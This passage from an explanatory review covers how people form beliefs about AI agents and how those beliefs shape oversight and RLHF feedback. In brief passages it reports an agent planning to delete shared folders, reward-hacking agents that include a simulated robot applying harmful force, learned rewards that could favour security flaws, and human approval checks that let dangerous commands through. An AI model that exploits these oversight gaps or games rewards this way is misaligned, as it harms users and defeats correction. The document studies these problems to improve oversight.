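Other results from the reanalysis also count against near-Bayesian learning. Fitted to these data, the Beta–Bernoulli rule predicted that participants would leave their reports unchanged in about 5% of trials, but they did so in 67%. Biswas and colleagues then compared 13 models of how a participant's reports changed over a task's ten rounds. Of 656 such sequences, a model in which the belief never moves fitted best in 233, one with separate learning rates for good and bad news in 171, and the plain Bayesian model in 6. The comparison method penalises models with more adjustable parameters, but that can't explain the gap between the unmoving and plain Bayesian models, because neither has any. Ten rounds are too few to tell reliably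 which model fits an individual, though. When the researchers simulated people whose beliefs never moved, the method identified the right model only 60% of the time, and it did worse with all the other models.

It is unclear what an unmoved slider means. The participant may have learned nothing, or may have shifted by too little to report. Some people also round to the nearest ten, and some get bored. Already being accurate does not seem to explain it, because participants whose reports never changed in any of the 30 rounds were off by about 30 points on average. The rest began about as far off but had narrowed their error to 21 points by the end of a task.

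The further the AI's result was from what participants expected, the more likely they were to change the belief they reported. Regular but only mildly informative feedback may therefore correct users less than Bayesian updating implies, at least in the beliefs they report.

### From one task to the next

When an agent books travel and then edits a contract, its user has to decide how far to judge it on the second job by how it did on the first. In the three-task experiment, a belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted an opening belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. The lower figure comes from a model that accounts for some people giving high numbers throughout. Once the participant's belief was in the model, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task did not help predict the next opening belief. People carried over their impression of the AI, which did not always match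 what it had done.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. That seems too strict. As far as the participants knew, one system was doing all three tasks, and someone who doesn't know how its skills are related has good reason to expect less of it on the next task after it performs poorly on one. The skills were unrelated here because the experimenters had scripted them that way. Carrying over too much would be a mistake, but the right amount depends on how closely an AI system's abilities are related, which varies between systems.

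In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Language models are the text-producing systems behind most current agents. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks in standard AI tests, on subjects from economics and law to logic puzzles. A respondent estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The *human generalization function*, $b(x\mid x',f)$, is the respondent's belief, after seeing model $f$'s answer to question $x'$, that the model will answer question $x$ correctly.

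The function matters because people use it to decide which jobs to hand over. Conventional tests score every model on the same questions. In ordinary use, the questions a model faces depend on what people think it can do, so its success rate is

$$\sum_x h(x\mid f)\,t(x,f(x)),$$

where $h(x\mid f)$ is the share of the work that consists of question $x$, and $t$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A change of model can alter both terms.

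In one of the paper's examples, two models can do all arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user tries both, correctly concludes that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, and gives it only arithmetic problems. After seeing the stronger model do multivariable calculus, she assumes it can also do the easier single-variable kind and gives it all three kinds of problem. If she has equal numbers of each, the weaker model gets every problem it is given right and the stronger one gets a third of its problems wrong, even though it can answer every question the weaker one can.

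The stronger model has still given twice as many correct answers. Whether it is the worse tool depends on how much harm a mistake does, and Vafa and colleagues accounted for this when they tested eight models. They scored how well people's beliefs would match each model's answers if users handed over a question only when they were at least 50%, 90%, 95% or 99% sure of a right answer. The more certainty users required, the more heavily the score weighted wrong answers. GPT-4, the most capable model, ranked first at the 50% threshold (0.569) and last at 99% (0.379).

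That reversal is dated, since all eight models are several generations old, and it was never strong evidence. At the 99% threshold, the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. The beliefs behind them were predicted by BERT, a small language model trained on the survey answers, and did not come from people who had used GPT-4. The reasoning about the two calculators doesn't depend on those scores and applies to any system whose abilities are patchy in ways that human abilities are not. In the survey, for instance, people who saw a model correctly track the positions of players in a football match became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, which it then got wrong.

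For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents did not revise their estimate. This seems to conflict with the carry-over between grammar, travel and pictures, but a single answer is much weaker evidence than ten rounds with a system, and some respondents may have changed their minds slightly without adjusting the number. In both studies, people extended what they had seen to things they hadn't, though the agent's abilities may not follow the same pattern.

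### When nobody supplies the right answer

Users often have to judge an AI system's advice without ever learning whether it was correct. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) studies how people respond to such advice. DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the hidden procedure that produces the advice. The 377 participants each looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then told them that the person was more likely over 21, or more likely under, and they could revise their estimate. After a few exclusions, this gave 60,252 pairs of estimates from before and after the advice.

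Advice had a large effect when it contradicted a confident guess and almost none when it confirmed one. Among people who had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less, the average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI disagreed. People who had leaned only slightly against the AI's answer changed their estimates by about 8 points.

Bayes' rule gives nearly the opposite pattern. The AI said "over 21" for 83% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not, so that advice should multiply the odds of "over 21" by about 2.8. Someone at 2.5% should rise to 6.6%, and someone at 45% to 69%. This calculation is rough because it assumes that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the participant's, which may not hold when both are looking at the same photograph. So the participants moved too far when they had been nearly certain and too little when they had been unsure. The large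 moves may still have been sensible, because first guesses fell on the right side of 50% only 62% of the time, and people who know they tend to overstate their certainty should back down when contradicted.

These beliefs are about faces, so they show only indirectly what people think of the AI. A survey at the end asked participants how often the AI had been right. The correct answer was 76%, and participants who knew nothing about its record estimated 67% on average. Another group had read at the start that its accuracy was about 76%, and had seen its success rates for each age group again in every round, but their average estimate was still only 68%. They also used the advice in much the same way as everyone else. The estimates come from one unpaid question after some 40 minutes of guessing ages, so they are only modest evidence against the idea that an agent can correct a user's expectations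 by announcing its own accuracy.

### Beliefs about what an agent will do

A belief about accuracy is a single number with a correct value, and users can report it on a slider. But knowing that her agent succeeds seven times in ten doesn't help the office worker predict whether it will delete a folder, or what it will do if the archive is full. For that, she needs what Expectation Alignment calls a planning function, her idea of how the agent chooses what to do.

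Beliefs of this kind can properly change much faster. Suppose that before she read the deletion plan, she gave an 80% chance to the agent's behaving like a careful colleague, who would propose deleting shared folders only 5% of the time. She gave the other 20% to an agent that takes the quickest route her wording allows, which would propose deletion 90% of the time. After the plan, Bayes' rule puts the probability of the second kind of agent at

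$$\frac{0.2\times 0.9}{0.2\times 0.9+0.8\times 0.05}\approx 0.82.$$

One plan has moved her estimate from 20% to 82%, whereas the counting rule moved it by 6 points for one failure. The plan also gives her a reason to be careful about the mailing list, a job she has never seen the agent do. The finding that people learn at half speed therefore doesn't apply here, because it compares them with a rule that leaves out most of what she learned.

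Neither the three-task study nor the face study asked people to predict an agent's actions. The prediction tests that Sanchez and colleagues list would come closer to doing so.

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tried to change how people think a system works. They asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to write a cover letter with one. Half watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a longer video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers deliberately put spelling or grammar mistakes in two of every five suggestions, and expected the better-informed group to catch more of them.

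The group that watched the longer video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use, but its letters contained more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues suggest that knowing how the system worked made people trust it too much. That is plausible, particularly because the video mentioned that the assistant filters its suggestions before showing them, which might lead viewers to think the mistakes had already been dealt with. But only 42% of this group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. Although that difference was not statistically significant, it could explain much of the result, because the test depended on noticing bad grammar. The pilot study, with eight people, had suggested the opposite effect. The safest conclusion is that an accurate account of how a system works can leave out the fact that matters for supervising it, in this case that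 40% of its suggestions were faulty.

### What users do as they gain experience

Developers have records of how people supervise agents over months of real work, which no laboratory study can match. These records show only what users did, so researchers have to guess at the beliefs behind their actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

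Experienced users interrupt agents more often than beginners do, although greater trust alone should lead to fewer interruptions. Anthropic attributes this to a change of method. Beginners check each step beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This fits the idea that people learn *when* an agent is likely to go wrong as well as how often. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or supply technical context it lacked, though an AI model classified the reasons.

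The figures also have more mundane explanations. They cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the article appeared the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had been running about five a day. Such frequent users may have been bolder from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval of every action by default, and part of the increase may come from people discovering that they could turn this off.

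The agent was changing at the same time. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A user who relaxed her supervision over those months may have been responding to a better agent. The Beta–Bernoulli rule cannot account for this change because it assumes a fixed success rate and gives old and recent failures the same weight.

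Experience with an agent is also easy to confuse with knowledge of the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which an AI model rated how well each user seemed to understand the task on a five-point scale. The agent took about 12 actions per request from an expert and about 5 per request from a novice. Most of that gap disappears when similar users doing similar work are compared, leaving about 9% more actions for each step up the scale. A programmer who lets the agent do a lot on its own may have learned a lot about the agent, or may just know exactly what to ask for. In a typical session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The office worker was surprised by how the agent would free up the space, which is the kind of decision users mostly leave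 to the agent.

Frequent approval does not prove trust either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to carry out a single action. Their belief that the next request is harmless is probably correct, and under the counting rule each harmless request strengthens it. Someone who starts at 90% with an $S$ of 10 will be at 98% after 50 harmless requests. But being right about the average request does not help users spot a dangerous one. When Anthropic slipped one dangerous command into the work of 1,053 paid testers, the testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check. That check has been the default for new sessions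 on several of Anthropic's plans since August 2026, so approval rates will reveal less about users from now on.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A plan gives the user far more to disagree with than a single command does. Anthropic does not separate users who reject a plan because the agent misread the request from users who want something else after seeing the plan.

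## How beliefs about an agent's ability alter the feedback people give

Developers train agents on user feedback, such as a user's rejection of a plan. This feedback can mislead an agent if the user misjudges what the agent has done, or if she approves or rejects an action because she is wrong about what the agent will do afterwards.

### From comparisons to an objective

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare examples of an agent's behaviour, and a program looks for a reward function that would explain their choices. The person comparing, known as a labeller, sees two *segments*, or short stretches of states and actions, and picks the better one. The program assumes that each segment $\sigma$ has a score in her eyes and that she usually picks the higher:

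$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-[\text{score}(\sigma_1)-\text{score}(\sigma_2)]\big)}.$$

If the first segment scores 2 points higher than the second, a person picks it 88% of the time. The program adjusts the reward function to make the choices people made as probable as possible, then trains a policy to maximize that reward. Some methods skip the reward function and fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

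The usual assumption is that the score is the *summed reward*, the total the agent earns within the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this assumption fails. In one segment, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the segment ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher summed reward, because the scrape is penalised and the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

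Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by its *regret*, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best available:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the most reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. The score is the negative of the regret. In a driving game on a grid, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the labeller's own. Comparisons based on summed reward do not guarantee this.

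The two accounts are closer than they look. Suppose that both segments start in the same state, that every action has a certain effect, and that later rewards count in full. Most of the terms in the regret then cancel, and either account amounts to comparing

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T),$$

where $V(s_T)$ is what the labeller thinks the agent will earn after the segment ends. Summed reward sets $V$ to zero, as if nothing followed. Regret sets it to $V^*$, as if the agent would do everything perfectly from then on.

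A program that makes the wrong assumption about how people judge behaviour learns the wrong goal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes they judge by summed reward. The program then learns how good each action is if the agent acts optimally afterwards, and treats that as the goal. This error matters more for agents that act over many steps than for most language-model training, where people compare single answers with no later steps.

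### Judging an action by what the agent will do next

Labellers have little reason to expect perfection from an agent that is still in training. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, therefore replace the optimal policy with $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, the policy the labeller thinks the agent will follow after training. Their *belief-based preference model* is

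$$P(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)=\frac{\exp\!\big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big)}{\exp\!\big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big)+\exp\!\big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t,a_t)\big)}.$$

The *advantage* $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how much better it is to take action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. A higher $\alpha$ means more consistent choices. In the simplified comparison above, the model's $V(s_T)$ is what the labeller thinks this particular agent would earn.

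Dandekar and colleagues illustrate the idea with two roads, a quicker one along the edge of a cliff and a longer one well away from it. A labeller who expects the car to be an excellent driver will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car turns out to be mediocre, it will have learned from her to drive where a small mistake is fatal. If she expects a poor driver and the car turns out to be excellent, it will take the longer road unnecessarily.

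A smaller example shows when a risky action is worth taking. From the starting state, a safe action leads to a reward of 0. A risky action leads to a state where the agent can win (a reward of 1) or lose (a reward of −1), depending on what it does next. If the agent would lose with probability $p$, the risky action is worth $1-2p$ before discounting, so it beats the safe one only when $p$ is below one half. A labeller who assumes optimal play always prefers the risky action, since an optimal agent never loses. If the real agent would lose 60% of the time, following her label lowers its expected reward from 0 to −0.2.

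How much can a wrong belief cost? Dandekar and colleagues compare the labeller with one whose beliefs lead to the best policy that any labelling of the same pairs could produce. Suppose she misjudges the value of one action in one state by $\delta$. Their Theorem 4.3 states that

$$J(\pi^{\delta}_{\text{post}})\;\ge\; J(\pi^*_{\text{post}})-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J$ is expected discounted reward, $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$ is that best policy and $\pi^{\delta}_{\text{post}}$ is the policy her labels produce. The theorem assumes that she compares single actions and never chooses inconsistently, that the policy stores a separate choice for each state, and that training obeys every label. If she makes several errors, the largest one takes the place of $\delta$. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, an error of 1 can cost up to 10, but only if the agent spends all its time in the state she misjudged.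 An appendix gives a tighter bound that weights each error by how often the agent visits the state. Neither bound covers neural networks, in which a label about one state can change behaviour in others.

The proof also requires the ideal belief to be accurate. Dandekar and colleagues describe it that way, but they also define it more loosely as any belief that leads to the best labels. Under the looser definition, the bound can fail. Suppose the agent in the risky example would always win, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A labeller who thinks it loses 49% of the time gives the right label, and one who thinks it loses 51% of the time gives the wrong one. The values they put on the risky action differ by only 0.036, so the bound limits the loss to 0.36, but the wrong label causes a loss of 0.9. The bound holds if one measures the labeller's error from the truth.

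Dandekar and colleagues also ran simulations on a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent moved at random some fraction of the time, and a simulated labeller compared its runs using an assumed rate of random moves, which could be wrong. When the agent never moved at random, labels based on the correct rate led to an average return of 7.92, and the best result from labels based on a wrong rate was 3.49. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels based on the correct rate led to an average return of −7.36. Labels based on a rate of zero led to −8.45, because the agent learned to walk too close to the cliffs.

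The accurate labeller did not always do better, though. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, the labeller who assumed the agent was perfect scored 3.11 and the accurate one scored 1.47. At 30%, the accurate labeller scored higher, at −3.70 compared with −4.07, but the confidence intervals overlap. The simulations show that beliefs can matter a good deal, but they don't show that more accurate beliefs are always better.

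Whether a labeller *should* allow for the agent's weaknesses also depends on how the training method uses her answer. These simulations used a method that fits the policy directly to the comparisons, so choosing the cliff road trains the car to take it. A method that first recovered her reward function could use choices that assume a perfect driver, then plan a safer route for the imperfect one. This would require an estimate of how bad a fall is, and her choices might show only that falling is bad.

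*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) proposes a way to separate a labeller's goals from her beliefs. In its example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. The labeller wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the grid on the left comes back on the right, so she prefers to see it move left. A program that assumes she judges by regret and understands the grid will conclude that she values something on the left. Marklund and Van Roy instead estimate the reward together with $V$, the future reward she expects, rightly or wrongly, from where a segment of the robot's path ends. This can work because two segments that end in the same place have the same $V$, so her choice between them depends only on the reward within each segment.

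They prove that, under two axioms, if $r$ and $V$ fit all her choices, then $r$ ranks whole futures as she does. The future she imagines depends on her beliefs about how the world works and how the agent will act, so the result holds even if she is wrong about either. One axiom requires her to believe that where a segment ends makes no difference to what happens in the long run. A fatal fall violates this axiom unless the car is reset after each trip.

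### Testing whether beliefs change labels

To test whether real people label in this way, Dandekar and colleagues asked 259 participants to compare clips from a driving simulator, with the stated aim of improving a self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well and overtake safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, the car drove the same route for the same length of time, once quickly and once cautiously, for example overtaking a slow vehicle in one clip and staying behind it in the other.

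Each group had 46 people after attention checks and random removals to balance the groups. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The difference was modest, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if one person is picked at random from each of these two groups, the crash viewer is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

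A video of a crash could also make people more nervous about driving in general, without changing what they think of this car. Dandekar and colleagues tried to check this by asking both groups that had watched a video which skills the car should learn, and had GPT-4 rate the answers for safety concerns. The crash viewers' answers expressed more concern. But anyone who has just watched a crash is likely to suggest that the car learn to avoid crashing, so the answers don't show whether the video changed their view of this car. The experiment is reasonable evidence that what labellers have seen of an agent affects their labels, but weaker evidence that it does so through the specific calculation in the belief-based model.

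Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limits and, between rounds of training, showing them recent examples of its behaviour. The examples need to be representative, because leaving out failures would bias the labels.

### Teaching people to answer as the program assumes

Developers can also get people to make choices that fit the assumptions already built into the training program. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a delivery game. A vehicle earns 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. It also loses points for each move and can pick up coins. Participants learned the scoring, then compared short stretches of driving.

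The researchers tried three interventions. They displayed each path's summed reward or regret, trained people to calculate one of these figures and choose by it, or changed only the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgement by summed reward, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgement by regret. The table gives the share of choices that agreed with the intended rule.

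| Intervention | Intended rule | Control group | Influenced group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Figures on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Summed reward | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | Summed reward | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a different game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Summed reward | 54.8% | 65.2% |
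| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Displaying the figures worked for both rules, summed reward and regret, but a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward function and would not need the labels. Training worked for both rules in the same game, but only training in summed reward carried over to a new game. People trained in regret found it harder to concentrate, and the control group already chose by regret most of the time, which left less room to improve. Rewording the question helped only with summed reward. In a version of the game with random tunnels, no rewording significantly increased agreement with the rule it was meant to encourage.

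These results come from only nine or ten people per group, except when figures were on the screen. The researchers had excluded many others for failing comprehension checks (33 of 60 in the experiment on wording). Although each person made about 50 choices, a few unusual participants could still shift the percentages.

Better agreement usually led to better learned rewards, though training in summed reward was an exception. When both segments have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change which segment has the higher total, so the program cannot learn the constant from these comparisons. The constant can make a large difference to the agent's behaviour, because a bonus for every step gives the agent a reason never to reach its goal. To learn the constant, the program needs pairs in which one path finishes early, and the training experiment had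 too few of them. Adding 50 such pairs with artificial labels improved the results.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express a preference without changing the underlying reward. In this game, that reward was a set of points the researchers had taught everyone, so the experiments couldn't show whether similar training would alter wishes people already had. People can follow a rule they don't share. On a seven-point scale where 7 meant "always agreed", those trained to use summed reward rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for those trained to use regret.

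Training people to judge paths by regret also teaches them, as a side effect, to assume that the vehicle will make no mistakes afterwards, because they learn to pick the path with the "biggest possible final score". The program can interpret their choices more easily, but if it fits a clumsy agent's policy directly to them, the agent will take the cliff road.

### What the labeller thinks has already happened

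A labeller can also misjudge the behaviour she sees, like the evaluators who wrongly thought a robot hand had grasped the ball. According to Lang and Forré, a trainer who wants to recover the labeller's values from such feedback must know which features of behaviour she cares about, how strongly each feature is actually present in anything the agent might do, and how strongly she believes it is present in each example she labels. It also helps to know of any limits on what she could plausibly value.

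Even with all of this, some values may remain hidden, as they did with the hand that was merely near the ball. In general, if $[\epsilon(o)](\omega)$ is again how far she believes feature $\omega$ to be present in example $o$, her marks cannot reveal a change $R'(\omega)$ in how much she likes each feature when

$$\sum_{\omega}[\epsilon(o)](\omega)\,R'(\omega)=0\quad\text{for every example } o \text{ she marks}.$$

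The ambiguity does harm only if the change would alter the value of something the agent could really do.

Lang and Forré give the example of a person evaluating code who fails to notice a security flaw. If she never believes that any of the code she sees has a flaw, her marks would be the same whether she hated flaws or loved them, and a program that learns from those marks could end up rewarding flaws. Suppose she gives the flawed code 5 points because she thinks it is valid and has no flaw. She then marks a second piece of valid code, notices that it has the same kind of flaw, and gives it −3. A trainer who knows what she believed each time can work out that she deducts 8 points for the flaw, and can correct the first mark to −3. This works only if she notices that kind of flaw at least some of the time.

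However, the trainer has to know that the first piece of code was flawed, which the evaluator missed. Lang and Forré suggest getting this knowledge from AI models. One capable model would represent what the code contains. A second would represent what the evaluator thinks it contains. This could be the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version of it. The program would learn the evaluator's values from the second model's representation and apply them to the first model's. The models' concepts need not match the evaluator's exactly, as long as they can express everything her beliefs and values could produce and introduce no ambiguity of their own.

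They propose this but did not test it. The weak point is the imitation of the evaluator. A model that writes like someone who missed the flaw may still represent the flaw internally. The program would then attribute the evaluator's 5 points partly to the flaw, and the trained agent would learn to put flaws in its code.

### The same answer from different people

The risky and safe actions show how far a label's meaning can depend on the person who gives it. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss costs $c$, and the labeller thinks the agent will lose with probability $p$. If she reasons consistently, she prefers the safe action when

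$$c>\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

If she thinks the agent loses half the time, choosing the safe action shows only that a loss is worse for her than a win is good. If she thinks it loses one time in ten, the same choice means a loss is more than nine times as bad as a win is good. If she thinks it loses one time in a hundred, a loss must be more than 99 times as bad. A program that assumes she expects perfect play can't explain the choice by any value of $c$. It has to treat the choice as a mistake or conclude that she likes the safe action for its own sake.

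Developers usually pool labels from many people, who may have seen the agent behave quite differently. Fitting a single reward function to their choices treats differences in their beliefs about the agent as differences in taste, or as noise. Even Marklund and Van Roy's method estimates only one $V$, so it would need a separate $V$ for each group of labellers who share a view of the agent, and a new one whenever that view changes.

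Instructions raise the same problem. The office worker told her agent to delete nothing because she thought it would do whatever was quickest. A colleague might give the same instruction because the office has a legal duty to keep its files. If the agent later shows that it checks the backup before deleting, the office worker may drop her rule. The colleague's reason still applies. An agent that has stored only the words "delete nothing" can't tell which of them to ask again.

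## How people change what they ask for after seeing an agent's work

The reason behind a request matters just as much when the office worker changes it after seeing the agent's work. She may have noticed an omission, learned what is possible, corrected a false belief about the agent, or formed a new preference.

### Four reasons for a changed request

Suppose the agent has archived the old folders, and the office worker finds the office lease in the archive. She always wanted it kept on the drive but didn't think to mention this, so she adds that instruction to her request.

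The agent's report also lists several hundred duplicate files. She has wanted to get rid of duplicates for years, but she didn't know software could find copies saved under different names. Now she asks the agent to remove them.

She also finds that the agent has moved a folder someone was still using. She had assumed it would check with people first, and she tells it to do so from now on.

Then she notices that the agent has arranged the archive by client. She had never thought about how to arrange one and, if asked, would have said she didn't mind. After browsing it for ten minutes, she likes it enough to want the main drive arranged the same way.

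All four changes add a line to the request, so the wording alone doesn't reveal the reason. Other evidence might.

| Reason for the change | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| She noticed an omission | A direct question beforehand would have got the same answer: keep the lease on the drive |
| She learned what is possible | Telling her about the option, without showing her any work, would have led to the same request |
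| She corrected a false belief about the agent | Her earlier prediction of its behaviour was wrong, and she wouldn't add the line for an agent that already checks with people |
| She formed a new preference | Her rating of the same outcome changed, or similar people who saw different work ended up wanting different things |

Researchers have to collect some of this evidence before the agent starts work, because people may later misremember what they wanted. But asking early can also create a preference, as when the office worker decides how she would like the archive arranged only because someone asked. A careful study would ask only some participants beforehand and compare them with the rest.

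### Changing the request while the goal stays the same

Researchers can largely rule out a change of preference by supplying the goal themselves. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) did this with 30 people, mostly graduate students, who were trained in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings for an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The goal was for the agent to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Eating keeps hunger away for only one step, the agent can't eat while thirsty, and at every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function was just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

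A correct reward function gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of the experts added other rewards or penalties to guide the learning. They tried about four reward functions each, and 53% ended with one that no longer described the task in every layout of food and water.

One expert set the reward at 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. Each number looks reasonable for a single moment, but the agent maximises the total. It can collect about 0.3 a step by staying at the water and drinking, while a trip to the food risks a long, thirsty walk back at −1 a step, so its best policy is never to leave the water. Most of the experts (83%) set rewards by asking how good each situation was, and only 30% talked about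 how rewards would add up. In Expectation Alignment's terms, they had the wrong planning function.

The experts' reward functions also came to fit particular learning algorithms. Someone who keeps editing a reward function until her agent learns well may end up with one that suits only that agent. Booth and colleagues first showed that this could happen by training agents on 5,196 reward functions under different settings of one algorithm. The reward functions' rankings under different settings were barely correlated (between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order). One reward function produced good results with a discount factor of 0.8 and very poor ones with 0.99.

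They then looked at the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. They judged that 15 (68%) had overfitted. One expert had discarded a reward function that scored 138,092 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm. But the test was looser than "overfitted" suggests. They counted anyone who had discarded a reward function that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. They didn't check that the submitted one did better with the expert's own algorithm, so an expert who simply made a bad last edit would count too.

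Still, these people rewrote their requests repeatedly while the goal stayed fixed. A program that treated the final numbers as a record of their wishes would wrongly infer that one of them wanted the agent to be hungry, as long as it wasn't thirsty. Booth and colleagues see their results as support for treating a written reward as evidence about the goal, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed. The problem probably extends beyond grid worlds, because people usually write rewards by trial and error. In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had written their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight groups of driving researchers who described their process had also used trial and error.

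Language models can now do this editing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains an agent with it, and revises it based on the results. Some of the trained agents scored well by behaving in ways nobody would have asked for. A simulated robot meant to scratch a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Anyone watching would have immediately added a limit on force. If a system revises rewards using only scores, nobody has the chance to notice that the limit is missing.

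### Criteria drift

People who have to set their own standards often change them as they look at outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* They watched nine practitioners, all of whom had built products with language models, write automatic checks for a model's work. The model had to pick out and describe up to three well-known people or other entities in each of 100 tweets. Participants thought aloud for up to 40 minutes while using a tool that suggested criteria, collected their ratings of outputs as good or bad, and chose the checks that best matched those ratings.

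The participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by marking. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant saw that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others "Nike", wasn't sure whether to object, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

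That looks like a preference the participant did not have beforehand. Another example is harder to classify. Two people first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most of them were. They may have decided that an occasional common noun does no harm, or they may still have wanted perfect outputs but concluded that this model wouldn't produce them reliably. Marking the same outputs again would help show which, but even those marks can mislead, since one participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks.

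Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because participants were adapting them to one model's behaviour and a new model could start the process again. That is a reasonable guess, but observing participants for 40 minutes on a task set by someone else can't establish it. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people refined and added criteria after reviewing outputs. It raises the question of how much of this is genuine drift and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs they saw. Some themes became less common in people's criteria after the review, possibly because the examples had narrowed their attention. So a user who drops a requirement after seeing an agent's work may still care about it.

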